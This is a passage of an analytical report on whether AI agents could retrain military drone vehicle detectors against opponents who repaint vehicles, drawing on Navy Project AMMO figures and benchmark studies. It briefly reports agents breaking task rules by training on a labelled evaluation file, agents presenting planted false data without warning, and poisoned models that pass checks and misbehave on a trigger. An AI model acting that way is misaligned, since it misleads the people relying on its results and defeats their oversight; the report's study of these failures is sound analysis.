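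### Where the saved time came from

Nobody has published a breakdown of AMMO's saving, but the two intervals that Domino reports allow a rough one.

Deployment is the clearer of the two because it starts with a finished model. It used to take six months, and engineers can't have spent all that time writing code. Most of it must have gone on waiting for maintenance, converting the model to run on the drone's computer and loading it onto the vehicle. The decision to separate software updates from hardware servicing probably saved more time than any single tool. An agent could do the conversion, but it could not have made that decision.

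Retraining is harder to divide up. Developers still build and refine the models, and their work now fits into six days. Unless the tools made them many times faster, modelling must have taken only a small part of the old 12 months. The rest presumably went on noticing that a model was failing, finding the images that showed why, and moving data between contractors who could not freely share it. Fiddler says that identifying what needed improving took significant effort under the old process. Engineers did this work, and software took over part of it. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025) likewise credits the saving to automating "critical aspects of deployment, monitoring, and governance", a list that does not include modelling.

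So tooling and access to data and vehicles account for most of the saving, and some of the tooling replaced engineers' routine work. Less is known about approval than about the other parts. The tools keep records that make a model easier to audit, but the published figures don't show how long an officer took to authorise a new model, before or after AMMO.

Agents cannot have been the cause, because the Navy's exercise took place in the autumn of 2023, about a year before the first MLE-bench results, in which agents still earned few medals. Later versions of the tools could include agents, and one supplier sells such a product. RoboticsTomorrow's *Latent AI Expands Edge AI Ecosystem with New Product Suite* (2025) describes Latent Agent, launched in June 2025, which helps developers match a model to the hardware it will run on. According to Carahsoft, developers give it instructions in plain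 language. It assists with the deployment step, and there is no published sign that AMMO uses it.

There is no public record of an agent retraining a fielded military model on its own, although secret programmes may have gone further. On the public evidence, armed forces have made retraining much faster by automating the tasks around the engineers' work, so an agent could cut at most about six days from AMMO's retraining step.

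The Navy may eventually produce a better measure. According to Domino, the Navy's July 2026 data and AI strategy adopts "mean time to effect", the time from raw sensor data to a result in an operation. Unlike the AMMO figures, this measure would have to include the days people spend labelling images and approving the model.

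## How far the evidence carries over to retraining against an adversary

No published test has had an agent retrain a failing military detector on new pictures while an opponent keeps changing its trucks. There is therefore no direct evidence that the benchmark and company results apply to that job, but there is a fairly good argument that they do.

### The case for transfer

Fine-tuning a detector on pictures of repainted trucks is a narrow task with a known method and a clear score. Agents do best on tasks like this, such as function calling, which Rank and colleagues tested, and telling ships from icebergs in radar images.

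A sceptic could reply that the training and test data in those cases came from the same source. But agents also do well on equipment that was not in their data. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested agents on 24 public datasets about wear and faults in machines such as bearings, batteries and jet engines. An agent had two hours and labelled data from some of the machines. It had to deliver a working program, which the researchers then ran on other machines of the same kind or, in a few cases, under new operating conditions. The score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the program removed:

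score = 100 × (1 − program's error / baseline's error),

with anything below zero counted as zero. GPT-6 Astra averaged 43, and the weakest of the four leading models, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 31. The best AutoML tool managed 19. Astra also implemented methods from 20 published papers, and only six of the 30 resulting programs beat its own designs.

This is the closest public test to giving a military force a detector for trucks that nobody has photographed. But a new bearing differs from the old ones only by accident, not because someone has disguised it. About one in twelve Astra runs also produced a program worse than the baseline.

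Retraining the same detector every month should also get easier with practice. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents worked through nine families of related tasks. On average, they reached better solutions sooner when they could keep their code and notes from earlier tasks. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a large advantage under stricter comparisons. The paper also recommends testing old assumptions before reusing them, which matters more when an opponent is trying to make them wrong.

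All this suggests that the results carry over to the training step, provided that the force has enough pictures with the right labels and that those pictures resemble what the drones will see next.

### Few pictures, and late ones

After an adversary repaints its vehicles, the first good pictures may take days to arrive and may number only in the dozens. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a way to start retraining without any. The team fine-tuned a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the detector both locates vehicles and identifies their types.

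The detector scored 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The researchers then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs and retrained the detector.

| Added to the training photographs | Plain vehicles | All camouflaged vehicles | Multi-spectral camouflage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Black bars over parts of the picture | 87.5 | 62.6 | 71.2 |
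| Artificial camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| Artificial camouflage, after showing the editing model real examples | 86.1 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

Artificial camouflage recovered a little under half of the lost points, although the detector had never trained on a real camouflaged vehicle, and it did no harm on plain vehicles. But it didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that was probably rare in the editing model's training data. The score for that type recovered only after the researchers fine-tuned the editing model on 14 real pictures of it. A new paint scheme is more like the multi-spectral case, because no image model can have trained on it before it appears. So artificial pictures may reduce the number of real ones a force needs, but the force will probably still need some.

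No agent took part in this study. People adjusted the editing instructions by trial and error, removed pictures with deformed vehicles and corrected the bounding boxes. An agent that can look at images could perhaps do most of this, but its makers would have to show that it can. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best mix of real and artificial pictures by comparing scores on the real camouflaged photographs, which a force would not yet have. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, where the vehicle is easy to find and hard to identify, whereas finding it may be the harder part from a drone.

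Fresh labels can improve a model more than good tuning does. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents trained models that the researchers tested on data from a later year. Some runs broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file from that year, though not on the test itself. Those runs scored between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run that kept to the rules scored 0.770. A force whose training data is out of date would gain more from a day of filming and labelling than from a better agent.

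Labelled pictures also give an agent its feedback. Yuxin Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a model's reasoning about images, and varied how often it could test candidate models on development questions. The starting model scored 41.9%. The agent submitted a model that scored 42.1% with 16 tests, but one that scored only 40.6% with four.

These results weaken the case for transfer when labels are scarce. Zhenling Chen and colleagues leave open whether an agent can help with a new type of machine that has no labelled data at all. They did ask agents to plan a model from the machine's documentation and a list of the files, without seeing any measurements. Astra scored about 30 when it carried out its own plans, compared with 44 when it designed the model after looking at the data. The loss was larger for obscure machines than for famous ones, and a truck repainted last week would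 be very obscure.

### How long a detector stays current

The following example is an illustration with made-up figures, apart from the six days, which is Domino's figure for the retraining step in Project AMMO. Suppose an opponent changes its paint every 30 days and retraining takes six. The detector is out of date for six days after each change and current for the other 24, or 80% of the time:

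share of time current = 1 − retraining time / time between changes.

Suppose engineering takes two of the six days, and collection, labelling and approval take the other four. Even if an agent did the engineering instantly, the detector would still be out of date for those four days in every 30, so it would be current 87% of the time.

The saving matters more against a faster opponent:

| Opponent changes every | Current with six-day retraining | Current with four-day retraining |
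|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 87% |
| 10 days | 40% | 60% |
| 7 days | 14% | 43% |
| 5 days | Never | 20% |

So the same two days could decide a fast contest, though they are only a convenience in a slow one. The formula is crude because it treats an out-of-date detector as useless, whereas the TNO detector still recognised many camouflaged vehicles. It also assumes that the force notices each change immediately. *When to Retrain* (2026) studies the delay in more detail, including the time the old model keeps running while its replacement is trained and deployed. Most earlier research on when to retrain assumed that a new model takes effect as soon as someone decides to build it.

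### Tests that don't match the next encounter

Bertran and colleagues' guarantee that an honest agent's score is roughly right holds only if the validation examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. When an opponent repaints its trucks, it does so to make the later cases differ from the validation examples, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, measured what happens when the final test differs from the one that guides the agent. Agents running on seven leading language models chose the training data for a small search model, which finds the right documents for a query. After each attempt, the agents saw the model's average score on five document collections. The researchers then tested the best version on five other collections, including questions about video games and research on Covid-19.

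| Who chose the training data | Score on the collections that gave feedback | Score on the hidden collections |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random selection) | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Seven agents (range of averages) | 36.2 to 40.5 | 26.2 to 30.2 |
| Human expert | 40.6 | 34.8 |

Every agent improved the score it could see but ended up below random selection on the hidden collections, and the agent with the best visible score had the worst hidden one. The expert improved both scores. This is the strongest evidence against transfer, because the agents broke no rules and the search model really had improved at what they were measuring. It got worse at searches they weren't measuring, much as a detector that an agent tuned on last month's stripes might get worse at recognising next month's.

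The result did not hold for function calling. When the same agents chose training data for that task, their models also beat random selection on a hidden test of a different kind, though they fell slightly short of a model trained on clean data. *FML-bench* includes a task in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue that changes between training and test. This is also distribution shift, but success with coloured digits would be little evidence of success with vehicles in snow.

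A separate test set does not always expose the problem. One dataset that Zhenling Chen and colleagues used came from air-handling units in buildings. Whoever made it had introduced the faults in every unit on the same schedule, so the date and time alone predicted them. Most of the leading agents used this pattern. Their programs scored up to 86 on units outside their training data, because those units shared the schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, the same programs scored about 18 or less.

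This was not reward hacking, since the task allowed the agents to use the time. Detectors can learn the same kind of accidental clue. If a force filmed all its striped trucks on one snowy afternoon, a detector might learn to associate snow with trucks. Testing it on pictures from a separate flight that afternoon would not reveal the mistake, so the force would need pictures from another day and place. The researchers point out that telling a real pattern from an accident of data collection requires knowledge from outside the data.

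The Navy has partly avoided this difficulty, because Navy SBIR told bidders it would evaluate their software on the same type of sensor used to train it. An agent would probably do well on such a test, but the result would apply only to the conditions in the Navy's data.

### Wrong labels and planted data

Analysts who label unfamiliar vehicles in a hurry will mislabel some. Agents assigned to repair bad data can fix a lot of it. Yuan and colleagues corrupted a set of about 40,000 function-calling examples in seven ways, for instance by pairing a request with the wrong command, and did not tell the agents which examples were wrong. A model trained on a random sample of the corrupted data scored 70. Models trained on the agents' repaired selections averaged between 81 and 82, about the same as one trained on the original clean data. This supports the view that the evidence carries over to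 military retraining, at least for text, where an agent can compare the request with the command.

Agents pay less attention to labels when their job is to raise a score. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that post-trained a language model over several days. Each read 30 to 70 excerpts from possible training data in the first six hours, but they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. A military force could reduce this problem by making label checking a separate task with its own deadline.

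An engineer's tools would also miss some wrong labels. Common methods for finding them rely on a model learning wrong labels more slowly than right ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) shows that this difference can disappear when inputs are degraded. If a truck is so blurred that it could plausibly be a bus, a model learns the label "bus" as easily as "truck", and these methods miss the error. Drone pictures taken at long range or in bad weather are often this ambiguous.

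An opponent can also plant misleading data. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether agents would notice. They altered datasets on five subjects, including the safety of self-driving cars, so that each supported a false conclusion, and put them in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI then researched the subjects in 450 runs in total, without being told about the planted data.

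The agents retrieved the planted data in 84% of runs and flagged the manipulation in 6%. In half of all runs, the final report presented the false conclusion without any warning. Some agents that found both the genuine and the altered dataset questioned the genuine one. Asking the agents for a more critical analysis did not make them any better at detecting the manipulation.

A structured check helped far more. The researchers told agents to look into each dataset's origin, compare it with related data and search for statistical oddities. Detection rose to 77%, and no report presented the false conclusion without a warning. But the agents still used the planted data in 40% of runs. That may be acceptable in a written report, which can include a caveat, but a detector trained on planted pictures can't include one. A force would therefore have to exclude suspicious pictures before training.

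The threat is smaller if a force trains only on pictures from its own drones and keeps a record of where each one came from. It would grow again if an agent added to a small collection with pictures from the internet, where agents usually get their data. Even a force's own pictures are not entirely safe, because a decoy that fools the analyst enters the training data with the wrong label.

Old or faulty data can do similar damage even without an opponent. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), agents completed 92% to 99% of 118 data tasks when their tools worked properly. Success fell to between 59% and 67% when the tools were made to return corrupted output without an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) found that all five agents it tested were weakest at handling stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Three of them gave India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although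 the year was in the data. An agent could similarly treat images of trucks in last season's paint as current.

These experiments weaken the case that the evidence carries over to retraining against an adversary, though they used text and tables rather than images. Nobody has published a test of whether an agent retraining a detector would notice images that an adversary had planted.

### An opponent who reacts

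In every benchmark so far, the test stays the same however well the agent does, but an opponent may respond to the new detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that patterns designed against a detector can reduce its performance considerably under realistic conditions, so the opponent's next change may be designed to defeat the new detector.

This changes the numbers in the timing example. Suppose the opponent repaints ten days after each new detector comes into use, rather than on a fixed schedule. With six-day retraining, the detector is current for ten days in every 16, or 63% of the time. With four-day retraining, it is current for ten in every 14, or 71%. That gain is smaller than it would be against an opponent who repainted every ten days regardless. The force also benefits because the opponent must repaint its trucks every 14 days instead of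 every 16, and repainting a fleet probably costs more than retraining a model.

If a force used one agent to build all its detectors, the detectors might share a weakness. Zhenling Chen and colleagues gave Astra short written plans of models that Luna had designed. Astra wrote its own code, but in 16 of the 44 cases where a comparison was meaningful, its program made exactly the same predictions as Luna's. Detectors built from one plan could likewise fail on the same trucks at the same time. A force could ask for several different designs, but it would then have to do more testing.

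No published study has let an opponent respond to an agent's model over several rounds, so there is no direct evidence on how well agents retrain against an adversary. Results on shifted tests do suggest that agents tune too closely to the situation in front of them.

### Isolated networks and small computers

Military images often can't leave a secure network. The Navy's SBIR program warned bidders that later work on the Navy's mine detectors might be classified, and required them to be able to obtain secret clearances. An agent that sends each step to a company's servers couldn't be used on such a network unless the company installed its model inside it.

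Models small enough to run on a single workstation are much weaker than the leading models. Zhenling Chen and colleagues tested two, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which scored 14 and 17 on the machine datasets, compared with 31 to 43 for the leaders. Qwen3.6 delivered no working program in 17 of its 58 main runs, nearly always because it ran out of time. In half of the failures the researchers read closely, it was progressing too slowly, often because one command had used most of the two-hour limit. In a third of them, it kept submitting a program whose output was empty.

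Outside advice did not help. Qwen3.6 delivered a working program in 32% of runs when given Astra's plans, down from 57% without them. Doubling the time to four hours roughly halved the failures but did not raise the average score. So a force could not simply have a strong model design the detector elsewhere and rely on a weak one to build it.

This is a strong reason to doubt that the evidence carries over to a laptop at the front. It is a weaker reason at a headquarters, where a force could afford a server for a much larger model and commercial developers may be willing to install their models.

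The finished detector also has to run on the drone's own small computer, and the evidence on this is mildly encouraging. When the researchers told Astra to simplify its designs by removing neural networks and replacing groups of models with single ones, its average score fell only from 44.2 to 42.6. An image detector would normally need a neural network, so it would have to be made lighter in some other way. But the result suggests that agents can build lighter models when instructed to, although most benchmarks don't include that instruction.

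### Errors that kill

A detector's mistake can direct a weapon at a civilian lorry or leave a real threat unreported. None of the benchmarks weights errors by their consequences, so a good average score doesn't rule out the most harmful errors.

The machine study's usual score counts any program worse than the baseline as zero, however bad it is. When the researchers let scores fall as low as −100, Astra's average dropped from 43 to 34 and Luna's from 31 to 18. Kimi K3 moved ahead of Astra with 38, although the difference was within the noise. A force that chose its agent by the usual average might therefore pick one whose failures were worse.

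Testing for rare errors takes many examples. As a second illustration, suppose a retrained detector finds all 20 striped trucks in a test. A detector with a true success rate of p would do this with probability p²⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.86, so the perfect result shows only that the true rate is probably above 86%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95% would take 59 trucks without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, or 93 trucks with one miss. Showing that it is above 99% would take 299 trucks without a miss.

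Such a strict test also rejects good detectors. A detector that finds 98% of trucks would find all 59 only about 30% of the time. When it failed, the force would either send it back for more work or be tempted to test it again until it passed.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the detector is shown 59 civilian lorries and raises no false alarms, its false alarm rate is probably below 5%, but it could still flag nearly one lorry in 20. Each example has to come from a separate encounter, since 59 frames of the same lorry are little better than one. People would have to find the lorries, though an agent could then run the test in minutes.

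A model that passes its tests may still fail in use. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) raises the possibility of models that pass a check for bias and misbehave only after a particular trigger. A clean result on stored pictures could mislead, as offline scores misled Meta's engineers, so it would be a reason to start a cautious trial in which people confirm what the detector reports.

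High benchmark scores therefore don't show whether a detector is safe enough to use. But they support letting an agent prepare candidate detectors for people to test, because a bad candidate does no harm if the test catches it.

### Don't engineers face the same obstacles?

A defender of agents could object that nearly all of these problems affect people too. An engineer can't train on pictures that nobody has taken, or make 20 trucks count as 59. Blurred pictures with plausible wrong labels mislead engineers as well as agents, and no engineer knows what the opponent will paint next. Deciding whether an agent can replace an engineer requires comparing the two on the same pictures.

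The objection is largely right, and it refutes the weaker arguments against agents. Scarce labels and slow approval limit people as well as agents, so they are not evidence that an agent would do worse than a person. Published human work is also less robust than it looks. Papers reported accuracies above 99% on one set of bearing data, but when Astra rebuilt three of their methods and Zhenling Chen and colleagues tested them on bearings kept out of training, accuracy was only 58% to 67%. The original papers may have used a different data split, which could explain some of the gap.

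There are few direct comparisons between agents and human experts, and their results conflict. In the search task, the expert's choice of data worked better than any agent's on the hidden collections. But Yuan and colleagues also had agents write training examples to teach a model facts from after 1930. All seven agents matched or beat the expert on that task, the best by 12 percentage points. The expert used simple rules without help from a language model, so an engineer with modern tools might have done better. There is no human comparison for planted data, and people might not have done much better than 6%.

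The objection does not supply the missing evidence in the agents' favour. Even if engineers and agents both struggle when the opponent changes its trucks, a high medal rate does not predict how either would do. The objection also overlooks that an engineer who sees a suspiciously good score can ring the drone crew and learn that all the pictures came from one snowy afternoon. An agent could ask the same question if the force gave it a way to do so, but in the machine study most of the leading agents found the pattern in the fault schedule and built it into their programs.
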